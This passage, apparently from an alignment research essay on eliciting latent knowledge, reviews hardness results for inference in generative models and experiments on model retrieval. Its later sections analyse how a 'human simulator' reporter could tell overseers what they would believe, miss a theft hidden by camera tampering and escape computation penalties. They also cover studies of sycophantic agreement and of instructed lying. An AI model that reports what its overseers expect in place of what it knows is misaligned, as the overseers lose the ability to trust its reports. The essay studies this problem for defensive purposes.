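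One could try to avoid the problem by training a second model to produce only texts that meet the condition, but this can't always work exactly. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, if P ≠ NP, there is an efficient autoregressive model and an easily checked property for which no other efficient autoregressive model can generate exactly the first model's texts that have the property.

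How hard it is to recover a hidden cause can depend on the order of the text. In "61 times 53 is 3233", the causes, the two primes, come first, and the model only has to multiply them. Asking which primes would lead to 3233 means conditioning on the end of the sentence. If the training data contain "3233 is 61 times 53", the model can start from the product, and training rewards it for naming the factors. The model then answers the question quickly, but for large products its answer will usually be wrong.

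In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) turn this into a theorem about prediction. They consider texts that consist of a logic formula followed by one of its solutions. Checking whether a text has this form is easy. But after reading only the formula, a predictor must give the probability that the solution begins with a 1, which is above zero exactly when some solution begins with a 1. With a small adjustment to the formula, a correct probability would show whether the original formula has a solution.

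The theorem holds even if training did the hard computation in advance and stored the results in the model's weights. It assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with the help of a polynomial-length string of advice. The advice may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself, and it can be anything, however long it took to find, so trained weights count as advice. Under this assumption, no model whose size and running time grow polynomially with the length of the text can get all these predictions right, even if it can make random choices and is allowed to be off by a fixed factor. A lookup table could contain every answer, but its size would grow exponentially.

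This supports part of the original objection. When the next observation depends on a sufficiently hard inference, no feasible predictor can predict it correctly in every case, so a predictor's correct predictions come from tractable computation.

But Lin and colleagues show that questions become intractable again if the model has hidden variables. Suppose the model first writes a hidden string and then a visible text that depends on it. For example, it could pick a solution and then write a formula that the solution satisfies, which is easy. Both the hidden string and the text are still easy to sample, and the model can produce kinds of text that an ordinary autoregressive model cannot. However, computing the probability of a given visible text may be infeasible, because it requires summing over every hidden string that could have produced that text. In the vault, too, the theft happens first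 and the footage comes afterwards.

### Flows and diffusion models

A normalising flow generates data by passing random noise through a series of reversible steps. This lets it produce a sample quickly and compute the exact probability density of any complete sample. But Whang, Lindgren and Dimakis (2020) prove in *Composing Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems* that sampling the rest of an output when only part of it is known is intractable unless RP equals NP.

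The proof needs only a single step. The step takes in random numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and *z*, passes the *x*'s through unchanged, and outputs *y* = *z* + *g*(*x*). The small network *g* returns a large number *M* when the *x*'s encode a solution to a formula, and zero when they are not close to one. Anyone with the whole output can undo the step by subtracting *g*(*x*) from *y*. But if we know only that *y* = *M*, then either the *x*'s are close to a solution or the noise *z* happened to equal *M*. The second case is far less probable when *M* is large enough, so nearly every correct sample of the *x*'s given *y* = *M* contains a solution. A sampler that is only approximately correct would find solutions too.

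The weakness of this construction is that it can depend on an observation the flow itself would practically never produce. If the formula has 300 variables and one solution, for example, fewer than one sample in 10²³⁰ would have *x*'s close to the solution. In response to their theorem, Whang and colleagues relax the condition so that *y* only has to be close to the observed value, and then train a second flow to approximate the answer.

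A stronger result holds for diffusion models, which many image generators use. Such a model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. At each noise level, its network computes how to change a noisy image to make it more probable. Posterior sampling means sampling images that could have produced a given measurement, such as a blurred or incomplete copy. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that if one-way functions exist, there are distributions that a diffusion model can sample quickly but for which every posterior sampling method takes longer than polynomial time. This holds even if the method only has to be roughly right on nine out of ten measurements drawn from the model's own distribution, so the result, unlike the flow theorem, applies to typical observations.

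The natural way to build such a distribution is to make each sample a random string *s* followed by *f*(*s*), where *f* is a one-way function. Like products of primes, these samples are easy to generate but hard to work backward from. But a diffusion model must also handle noisy versions of its data. At a moderate noise level, a noisy point may be near a huge number of pairs of *s* and *f*(*s*), and computing which way to move the point to reduce the noise might be intractable. In that case, no network of reasonable size could model the data.

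Gupta and colleagues solve this by putting *f*(*s*) in the fine detail of the data. They represent each bit of *s* by a number close to one of two widely separated values, and each bit of *f*(*s*) by a number drawn from a bell curve but restricted to a fine grid whose position depends on the bit. If the grid spacing is 0.1, one value of the bit gives numbers such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the other gives numbers halfway between, such as 0.05 and 0.15.

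When the noise is high, the grids for both kinds of bit blur into the same smooth bell curve, so the network can ignore *f* and treat each number separately. When the noise is low, the network can read *s* from the widely separated values. It then computes *f*(*s*) in the easy direction to get the right grid for each of the other numbers. The grid spacing is small enough that one of these methods works at every noise level, so the network never has to invert *f*.

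An observer who measures only the numbers on the grids, accurately enough to tell which grid each is on, can read off *f*(*s*) but not *s*. Gupta and colleagues show that a good enough posterior sampler would recover a matching *s* at least a quarter of the time, and no efficient algorithm can do this if *f* is one-way. Drawing samples until one fits the measurement takes time that grows exponentially with the number of measured values. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, no general method can do much better.

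### How far the constructions reach

The theorems make different assumptions, and only some of them concern typical cases.

| Source | What is hard | Assumption | Hard in typical cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and colleagues, "or" gates | computing the probability of an output | #P is not contained in P/poly | not shown |
| Kearns and colleagues, hidden coin | learning an evaluator from samples | the quadratic residue assumption | yes |
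| Lin and colleagues | predicting the next symbol | NP is not contained in P/poly | not shown |
| Whang and colleagues | conditioning a flow on part of its output | RP ≠ NP | not shown |
| Gupta and colleagues | posterior sampling with a diffusion model | one-way functions exist | yes |

Both typical-case results rely on data deliberately constructed to contain a cryptographic problem. Gupta and colleagues concede that their distribution is not very "nice", and that approximate posterior samplers are routinely used with decent results. They conclude that any theory of why these samplers work would have to make assumptions about the data. Natural images may well satisfy such assumptions. The missing half of a photographed face depends on the visible half in many loose ways, and nothing suggests that filling it in requires inverting a one-way function. Lin and colleagues leave open whether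 their result holds for most easily checked languages or only for unusual ones.

Decent results are weaker evidence than they may appear, though. Pachet and Roy point out that practical methods for making a model meet a condition can produce many convincing outputs but get their relative probabilities wrong, and may omit some valid outputs. These errors may not matter when restoring a photograph, but they matter a great deal when estimating whether the probability of a theft is 1% or 60%, since a sampler could return only plausible scenes in which the diamond is safe. How far trained models' answers are from the correct probabilities is an empirical question.

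People also deliberately build one-way functions into the world. Computers store passwords in a form that is meant to be infeasible to reverse, and encrypt most of what they send over networks. A predictor trained on a modern building would encounter both, and ordinary encryption is enough to produce ARC's example of a ciphertext. Some questions about the predictor's world are therefore probably intractable, but the question of where the diamond is need not be. A thief might send encrypted instructions to an accomplice, but the diamond's location also affects weight sensors, doors and many other things that are easier to interpret. The question would be intractable only if all of the available evidence depended on the diamond's location through a computation that is hard to reverse.

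### The cryptographic assumptions after 2026

Breaking a cipher would not refute the results that assume only that classes such as RP and NP differ. The hidden coin example depends on factoring being hard, because anyone who can factor *N* can tell squares from non-squares. The diffusion theorem assumes only that some one-way function exists, and factoring is just one source of candidates.

The factoring records of September 2026 do not seriously threaten this argument. *Is RSA broken?* attributes them to faster engineering on graphics chips rather than new mathematics. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November Google DeepMind's AI agents found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, but that keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure.

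Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave more reason for doubt in a joint statement on 5 December, after these assurances about longer keys. Their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies support a faster move to post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. These standards are meant to replace systems including RSA, whose security depends on factoring. The statement doesn't show that factoring is easy, but factoring is now a less reliable basis for arguing that some inference is infeasible. A large enough quantum computer could factor efficiently in any case.

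Other AI results concern lattices, the grids of points in many dimensions that underlie several of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, examines an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve certain problems on highly structured lattices in time that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial. The algorithm would need vastly more computation to break the standards in use than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Anthropic reported no better attack by an ordinary computer on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure.

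One-way functions based on unstructured lattices therefore remain credible, even against quantum computers. If factoring became easy, the screen in the vault could show the output of one of these functions instead of a product of primes, and the example would work the same way.

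## What do trained models do with questions that need extra inference?

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a question needs more than that, the model can write out intermediate steps first, or it can answer at once and risk being wrong. A wrong answer has at least three possible explanations: the model never learned the relevant fact, it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it, or it learned everything the answer depends on but did too little computation to infer the answer. All three can produce the same wrong answer, but the hardness results concern only the third.

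### Chaining short inferences

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trained small transformers on samples from Bayesian networks, so they could compute the correct answer to every question. Each of their ten networks had 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 randomly placed arrows. Each model was trained on a million samples from one network, but each sample covered only a small neighbourhood of that network. For each network, they also picked 25 pairs of variables that carry a lot of information about each other but aren't directly connected, and excluded any sample containing both members of a pair.

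They then gave the model the value of one variable in a pair and asked for the probability of the other. The training data settle the answer, but only through the variables in between. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *B* has probability 0.9 when *A* is true, and that *C* has probability 0.8 when *B* is true and 0.1 when it is false. If *A* affects *C* only through *B*, then

P(*C* | *A*) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

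A model trained on examples of *A* with *B* and *B* with *C*, but never *A* with *C*, has to use *B* to infer this number.

In direct prediction, the model gave the probability immediately. In scaffolded generation, the researchers told it which intermediate variables to fill in first, and averaged the result over ten runs. In free generation, the model chose the intermediate variables itself. Scaffolded and free generation were about equally accurate, and both were significantly better than direct prediction. Predictions were significantly worse when the model filled in irrelevant variables than when it filled in relevant ones.

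The models had clearly learned the individual links. For strongly related pairs that appeared together in training, direct prediction was typically off by only about 0.06. But when Prystawski and colleagues drew the neighbourhoods from the wrong graph, so that variables appearing together had little to do with each other, the models mostly predicted the target's overall probability, and reasoning did not fix this. When each sample contained nearly every variable, reasoning made little difference.

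Combining local data with reasoning also reduced the amount of training needed. Using free generation, a model trained on local data came very close to the correct probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on complete samples, including the tested pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well by direct prediction.

A model can therefore answer questions that never came up in training, and can work out the steps to the answer by itself. But these networks were sparse enough for variable elimination to handle easily, and each question involved only one observed variable. The experiment shows that a model can have learned more than its immediate answers reveal, but not what happens when no short chain of steps leads to the answer.

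### Probabilities of distant events

A model that predicts the next event also implies a probability for every event further ahead, but it doesn't output those probabilities. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, worked out how much computation it takes to get them exactly. If there are *V* possible events at each step, the number of calls to the model grows as follows:

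| Question | Calls for an exact answer |
|---|---|
| What happens next? | 1 |
| What happens *K* steps from now? | about *V*ᴷ⁻¹ |
| Does event *a* first happen at step *K*? | about (*V* − 1)ᴷ⁻¹ |
| Does *a* happen before *b*, looking *K* steps ahead? | about (*V* − 2)ᴷ |

One dataset records which of 88 phone apps people opened. Computing the exact probability that someone will open a given app ten steps from now would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ calls to the model.

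The experiments compared estimators with the same budget of roughly 10, 100 or 1,000 model calls per question. Beam search follows only the most probable paths and adds up their probabilities, so it can only underestimate. Importance sampling samples only paths that fit the question, then weights each path to correct for this restriction. To estimate the probability that someone first opens a certain app at step three, it rules the app out at steps one and two and forces it at step three. If the model gave the other apps a combined probability of 0.9 at step one and 0.8 at step two, and the chosen app 0.5 at step three, the path's weight is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The average weight over many paths is an unbiased estimate of the probability. A hybrid method uses beam search for the most probable paths and importance sampling for the rest.

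Boyd and colleagues tested these methods on recurrent networks, an older kind of sequence model, trained on app use, product reviews, online course activity and Shakespeare. They asked about events 3 to 11 steps ahead. Errors grew as the events got further away, and beam search got worse quickly on three of the four datasets. The hybrid had the lowest median error throughout.

They also tested GPT-2, an early language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An exact answer about an event four tokens ahead would take more than 10¹⁴ calls to the model. With about 1,000 calls, importance sampling had a median relative error of 13%, compared with 82% for beam search. Beam search does badly when the probability is spread over many paths, because the few paths it follows account for very little of the total probability.

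A useful estimate can therefore take little computation even when the exact answer takes an exponential amount. But these questions involve predicting an unknown future from a known past, which is the easy direction, and the better estimators improve on forward sampling mostly for rare events. They would not help find the hidden cause of footage the camera has already recorded.

Boyd and colleagues measured errors against the model's own distribution instead of real events. This is the right standard for extraction, which aims to report what the model implies even where the model is wrong. But beyond four steps they could not compute the model's exact answer, so they approximated it with a much longer run of importance sampling.

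### The order in which a model fills gaps

A masked diffusion model trains on texts with randomly chosen tokens hidden, and learns to predict them from the visible tokens on either side. It therefore has to infer causes from effects as well as effects from causes. Kim, Shah and colleagues found in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) that such a model predicts some hidden tokens far better than others, and that it can often avoid the hard predictions by filling in the easy tokens first.

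The standard procedure fills the gaps in random order. The adaptive procedure compares the model's two most probable values for each gap and starts with the gap where they differ most in probability. In Sudoku, that means filling a cell whose digit is nearly certain before one where two digits seem equally likely. Both procedures use the same trained weights. The table gives the share of puzzles solved, and the last column is for a larger left-to-right model that learned a good order for each puzzle from its training data.

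| Puzzle | Random order | Adaptive order | Left-to-right, taught an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 6.88% | 89.49% | 87.18% |
| Zebra (a logic puzzle with verbal clues) | 76.9% | 98.3% | 91.17% |
| Harder Sudoku | 3.62% | 49.88% | 32.57% |

The model's weights contained enough to solve nine puzzles in ten, though anyone who saw only the 6.88% would probably conclude that it had not learned Sudoku. The rule for choosing the next cell matters a great deal. Picking the cell with the most probable digit, without comparing that digit with the second most probable, solved only 18.51% of puzzles.

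The harder Sudokus need either trial and error or a strategy that was missing from the training puzzles, and half of them stayed unsolved. Filling in the easy gaps first helps only while easy gaps remain.

Kim and colleagues also built a dataset that resembles a world with hidden causes. Each sample starts with random bits, followed by statements of whether the three bits in each of many fixed triples are all equal. Computing the statements from the bits is easy, but recovering the bits from the statements is a constraint satisfaction problem, which they argue can be intractable even in typical cases. The trained model had larger errors on the bits than on the statements.

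The researchers had no exact answers to compare with, so they measured the error as the distance from a similar model that had trained for much longer. The result shows that the bits take longer to learn, but not whether any amount of training would be enough. It is therefore only indirect evidence that the inference takes a lot of computation.

### Facts that a model has stored but does not produce

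Models get some questions wrong even when no chain of reasoning is needed. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much factual knowledge three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters hold but don't express. For each question, it paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and calculated the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The scores were either external, based only on the model's output probabilities, or internal, produced by a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.

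One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" a probability of almost zero. But the classifier ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones. Of the eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the model's output probabilities ranked three correctly and the classifier ranked all eight correctly.

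Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. The internal measure was on average 40% higher than the best external one (14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma). In 9% of cases, no sample was correct, but the classifier ranked the correct answer first once the researchers added it to the samples. Choosing the sample the classifier ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

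Drawing more samples is therefore an unreliable way to extract what a model has stored. A reporter that answers yes-or-no questions has an easier task, because it only has to score two given answers. But the classifier needs labelled training examples, and the researchers mostly chose questions that the model already answered correctly. Nobody could be sure of having such labels for thefts that fool the people watching.

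In a related failure called the reversal curse, language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained models on facts about invented celebrities. One set of sentences always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another always gave the description first, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes. The models could not generalise to the opposite order. Going from the film to its director takes no hard computation, unlike factoring a product of primes, so the hardness of inference cannot explain the failure.

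Changes to the training data help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) shows that a smaller addition to the data can be enough, even for a transformer with a single layer. *DiffER* (2026) finds the same weakness in diffusion language models, even though these models learn to fill gaps in any order, and attributes it partly to lopsided training data.

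The curse is much milder in recent large models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. On facts it had stored, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Writing out reasoning before answering narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice versions, the reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, which suggests that the models had stored the link but could not always retrieve it. However, real facts may appear in both orders in the training data, so this doesn't show that the facts about invented celebrities were stored in a reversible form.

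Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if a model, without thinking, usually completes it correctly when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. They count it as known if the model usually answers four questions about it correctly, two in each direction. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% of them without thinking. With thinking, that share fell to 11–12%. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not known without thinking, and only 5–20% of those that were not stored.

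Extra computation can help a model answer questions even when they have no intermediate steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated phrase on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so part of the benefit came from the extra computation.

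On one set of questions, the empty phrase helped most at about 2,000 tokens and less beyond that, and it never helped as much as real reasoning. Real reasoning also brings up related facts that make the answer easier to retrieve, but the model is more likely to answer wrongly if it invents some of those facts. Retrieval evidently takes computation too, so there is no sharp line between failing to retrieve a fact and doing too little inference.

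### Harder problems and more thinking time

When the inference is easy, reasoning can remove nearly all the error. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared language models' beliefs with exact Bayesian updating as evidence from experiments came in. Without reasoning, the models drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments, even where a simple formula gives the answer. Recent models with reasoning switched on stayed close to the correct probabilities however many experiments there were. An earlier study, *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), gave models samples from a distribution and asked about its joint and conditional probabilities. Larger models did better, but performance could drop by more than 60% as the input grew longer.

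Satisfiability problems can be made harder without changing the rules. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, took formulas that have no solution and made a small edit to each, such as negating one variable in one clause, to produce a second formula that has one. A model got credit only if it classified both formulas in a pair correctly, so random guessing would score 0.25 and always answering "satisfiable" would score zero.

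With three entries per clause, GPT-5 scored 0.79 on formulas with 25 variables and 0.35 on formulas with 50, though the second figure is uncertain because about four in five runs timed out. Models not designed for reasoning typically scored below 0.2 on formulas with 25 or more variables. With two entries per clause, where a fast method exists, GPT-5 still did well at 50 variables. It could evidently handle the task and the notation, so its score most likely fell on the harder formulas because they require a longer search.

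But that search was too long only for GPT-5's own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues used a standard solver to label all their formulas, including some with 140 variables. A model that can run such a program could easily solve formulas of these sizes, so the scores are little evidence of how models handle inference that no computer could do.

The effect of more thinking varies widely between tasks. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests models on logic puzzles, many types of which are NP-complete, and reports an 81-fold improvement for GPT-5.2 across its reasoning-effort settings. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that the accuracy of five earlier reasoning models fell to almost zero once puzzles passed a certain complexity, and that the models wrote less reasoning at that point.

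Reasoning may not help even on a trivial task. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested models on exact counting at increasing lengths. Claude Fable 5 was almost always right up to 317 and failed soon after. Across 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens but did not change the median model's limit. Counting to 400 is not a hard inference problem, so a model's failure on larger versions of a task is poor evidence that the inference was intractable.

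Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, directly tested whether models fail on the same formulas that are hard for solvers. Verma built two families of unsatisfiable formulas from graphs. The formulas had similar sizes and clause densities, but one family used ladder-shaped graphs with a treewidth of two and the other used highly connected graphs. A standard solver ran into up to 51 times as many dead ends on the highly connected family. If search difficulty caused the models' errors, the models should have done better on the ladder family. Llama 3.3 was 20 points more accurate on that family and Mistral Large 3 was 17 points more accurate, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. The overall difference was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance.

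Superficial changes could matter much more. Renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses of another type of formula lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy by 93 points on average, even though these changes leave the logic untouched. Verma also found that a reasoning model did not consistently write more for formulas that were harder for the solver.

These formulas are hard only for a certain kind of solver. They consist of odd-or-even constraints, so Gaussian elimination would solve both families quickly. The experiment shows that one cannot infer the cause of a model's errors from how hard a problem is for one algorithm, but it doesn't show that models can solve intractable problems.

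### Telling the explanations apart

The experiments suggest several tests, with different expected results for each explanation.

| Test | Never learned | Learned, not retrieved | Inference too costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the text leading up to the fact | still wrong | usually right | little change |
| Offer the correct answer among others | near chance | often right | right if the answer is easy to check |
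| Allow more reasoning | small gain | often a large gain | gain until the search gets too long |
| Ask an easier question that uses the same facts or rules | still wrong | may still be wrong | right |

Letting a model reason for longer is, by itself, a weak test of whether it is retrieving an answer or inferring it, because reasoning helps with both. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses a better comparison, which first establishes which facts the model has stored. But this method needs a text that states the fact, and no such text exists for a theft that only the predictor could detect.

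The best evidence that a question needs extra inference comes from comparing it with an easier version. Prystawski and colleagues could show that their models had learned the links before testing the chains, and Zhang and colleagues could compare two kinds of formula with the same notation. Kim and colleagues kept the weights fixed and changed the procedure, which can show that a model had learned enough to solve a puzzle, but only once a better procedure succeeds. If every procedure fails, the model may lack the facts, or nobody may have found the right procedure yet. Any test that compares easy and hard versions also needs Verma's control, which rewords the problem without changing its logic, because differences in wording could otherwise be mistaken for differences in difficulty.

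None of these experiments involved an inference that is infeasible for every known method. The machine that multiplies two secret primes could provide one. Researchers could train a model on the machine's products without revealing the primes, then ask it to factor larger and larger numbers. If the model succeeded on small products and failed on large ones, they could give it one of the primes of a large product. If it then found the other by division, that would show that it understood the question and could do the arithmetic, and that it had failed only at finding the first prime.

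## Does penalising a reporter's computation favour honest answers?

Labels alone cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator, because the two agree on every case that people can label. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty that would be higher for the human simulator. Training would minimise

error on the labelled answers + λ × penalty,

where the constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. If both reporters get every labelled answer right, the reporter with the lower penalty wins. The penalty can depend on how a reporter reaches its answers as well as on the answers themselves, and one candidate is the time it takes.

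### Looking up an answer or working it out

The human simulator has to do inference in a model of everything a person believes to work out what that person would believe about the diamond. The direct translator only has to look up the result of the predictor's inference and put it into human terms. If the simulator needed 10⁹ steps per question and the translator 10⁶ (invented numbers), a penalty on computation time would strongly favour the translator.

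But the amount of computation the translator needs depends on the predictor's size. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ nodes, where answering almost any question may require looking at a great many of them. If the translator has to read 1% of the nodes, at one step each, it needs 10¹¹ steps, a hundred times as many as the simulator. The human's network doesn't grow with the predictor, so a large enough predictor could always make translation slower than simulation. A penalty on the reporter's size has the same problem, because a more complicated predictor may need a longer dictionary.

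This assumes that the simulator can finish its inference in a fixed time. The human's network also contains hard inference problems, and on those the simulator would have to run longer or accept more mistakes. The translator would avoid both by reusing the predictor's work, and a larger predictor may have done more work for the translator to reuse. Which reporter is faster therefore depends on the training questions. The counterexample to the time penalty is a training set with only easy inference problems. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than their earlier ones, because someone might find a training set hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

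Another response is to start with a predictor so small that translation is the reporter's easiest method. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest proposal to train a series of increasingly capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and to penalise only the complexity of the change from one reporter to the next. Updating a translator might then always be simpler than replacing it with a human simulator. This fails if a predictor starts to use a second, very different model of the world, because the translator would need a new component for that model, and adding a human simulator for that part could be simpler.

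### The operator and the ciphertext

Harder training questions are useful only if someone can label them correctly. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label the results. Suppose the camera's software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that copied the observer's reasoning would get this case wrong.

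A simulator that checks all 100 vulnerabilities would get it right. This takes about 33 times as long as checking three, so a time penalty would count against it, but the extra time still doesn't increase as the predictor grows.

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues describe an operator who writes a text and encrypts it. The operator can label the case immediately, but an observer with exactly the same abilities would take exponentially long to recover the text, because there are far too many possibilities to check. No human simulator could answer a training question about the text, but the question doesn't help the time penalty favour the direct translator if the predictor sees only the ciphertext. The predictor can't recover the text either, so the direct translator has nothing to look up and both reporters fail.

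A useful training question would have to be hard to answer from the observations but already solved inside the predictor. Ordinary tampering might provide such questions. If the predictor correctly predicts that the footage will look normal after a hack, it has presumably identified the vulnerability, and must have done so by a feasible computation. Christiano and colleagues infer that a simulator doing the best inference it can would identify the vulnerability too, though they say the argument has subtleties. Even if they are right, the simulator might have to repeat a long search whose result the translator can take directly from the predictor.

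The machine that multiplies two secret primes suggests a more extreme case. When a predictor generates a future by forward sampling, the direct translator can read the primes from the predictor's state, while the human simulator gets only the predicted footage and has to factor the product. With large primes, the translator would be far faster. No operator exists to label a sampled future, but people can check the reporter's answer by multiplying.

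But that advantage applies only to questions about the primes. A reporter could look up the primes in the predictor and still simulate a human when someone asks about the diamond. To rule this out, the hard problem would have to involve the facts people want to know, in cases where they can tell whether the answer is right.

Christiano and colleagues think a mixed reporter of this kind would still be progress because it would contain a direct translator. They suggest separating the translator from the rest with imitative generalisation, a proposed method that searches for information that would help people do a task well themselves. If the most helpful information included the translator, people could use it and leave out the shortcuts that lead to false answers. Christiano and colleagues estimate a less than 50% chance that their penalties can be improved enough to force bad reporters to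 contain a translator.

### Counting the steps in the Game of Life

ARC's most detailed comparison of how much computation the two reporters need uses its version of the Game of Life. The people in this world see only counts of live cells. They think in terms of objects, such as a "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally, and they have rules for what happens when objects collide. A D is actually a particular pattern of live cells.

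Both reporters find the probability of a D at a certain place and time by going through the cell histories that are still possible under the predictor's model. For each cell history, the direct translator checks whether the cells match the pattern for a D, while the human simulator finds every history of objects that fits the counts people would see.

Both reporters go through the same list of cell histories, so the list's length doesn't affect the comparison. Christiano and colleagues assume that it takes little computation to look up the pattern for an object, compute the counts, and read an object's position from a history of objects. The steps that still take substantial computation are the translator's pattern matching and the simulator's search for histories of objects that fit the counts.

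Suppose the objects people care about are made of many more cells. Matching a pattern means checking every cell in it, so the translator's computation grows in proportion to the number of cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that people in a world of larger objects would also observe it in coarser units, so the computation needed to test histories of objects would grow more slowly. For example, if matching takes *n* steps for an object of *n* cells and human inference takes 10⁶ × √*n* steps, the two take the same number of steps at 10¹² cells. Beyond that size, the honest reporter is slower.

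This shows only that translation could be slower than human inference. In the pseudocode, human inference tests every possible history of objects, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of objects and time steps. An object might therefore have to be extremely large before matching its cells took longer than testing those histories.

The translator could also save time by checking a random sample of cells. If every other pattern that might be there differs from the right one in at least 1% of its cells, a sample of 1,000 cells would miss the difference only about once in 23,000 tries, however large the object is. But a thief who knew about the sampling could make a fake that differed in far fewer cells. So how much computation honest translation needs depends partly on how closely fakes can match the real object.

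### Reading the predictor's early variables

A reporter that relies on the predicted footage is suspicious, because the footage is the last thing the predictor computes. An honest reporter should be able to use variables computed earlier, such as those that represent the diamond. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising a reporter for all the computation the predictor needed to produce the variables that the reporter reads. They compare this to attaching a reporter to every layer of a neural network and preferring the reporters attached to early layers.

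The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which carry no penalty, and redo all of the predictor's computation itself. In the pseudocode, the reporter receives only the question, the random numbers from which the predictor generates a world, and the other inputs. It has to recompute any other variable it uses, so using later variables automatically incurs a larger penalty.

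Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts up a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips an hour later. An honest reporter can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed that the theft succeeds. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what people will believe.

In the counterexample, the robber instead tampers with the camera first, so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without causing a mistake,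 the penalty favours it, and the reporter will miss the theft.

Something similar happens in language models that agree with a user's mistakes. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user stated a wrong answer. They copied the model's internal state at the end of the prompt from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, one layer at a time, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. Copying began to help at around layer 12. In a control experiment, they swapped the labels of two answers instead of adding an opinion, and copying had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. The user's opinion had therefore reached the end of the prompt about five layers before the model retrieved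 any answer. Results for two other models were similar.

A reporter with a strong incentive to read early layers could therefore learn to repeat what the user believes. But the users in this experiment stated their opinions outright, whereas in the robber example the model would have to work out what people would believe. So the experiment shows only that the order of computation in the counterexample can occur.

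Other experiments give mixed evidence on where a model represents the truth. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) studied a model instructed to lie, using simple classifiers called probes to read its activations. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest answers also worked when the model lied. After about layer 23, many gave the wrong result up to 90% of the time, as if the model had first estimated the truth and then negated it. This supports reading earlier layers. But *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that when the user had stated a wrong answer, the model did not strongly prefer the correct one at any layer.

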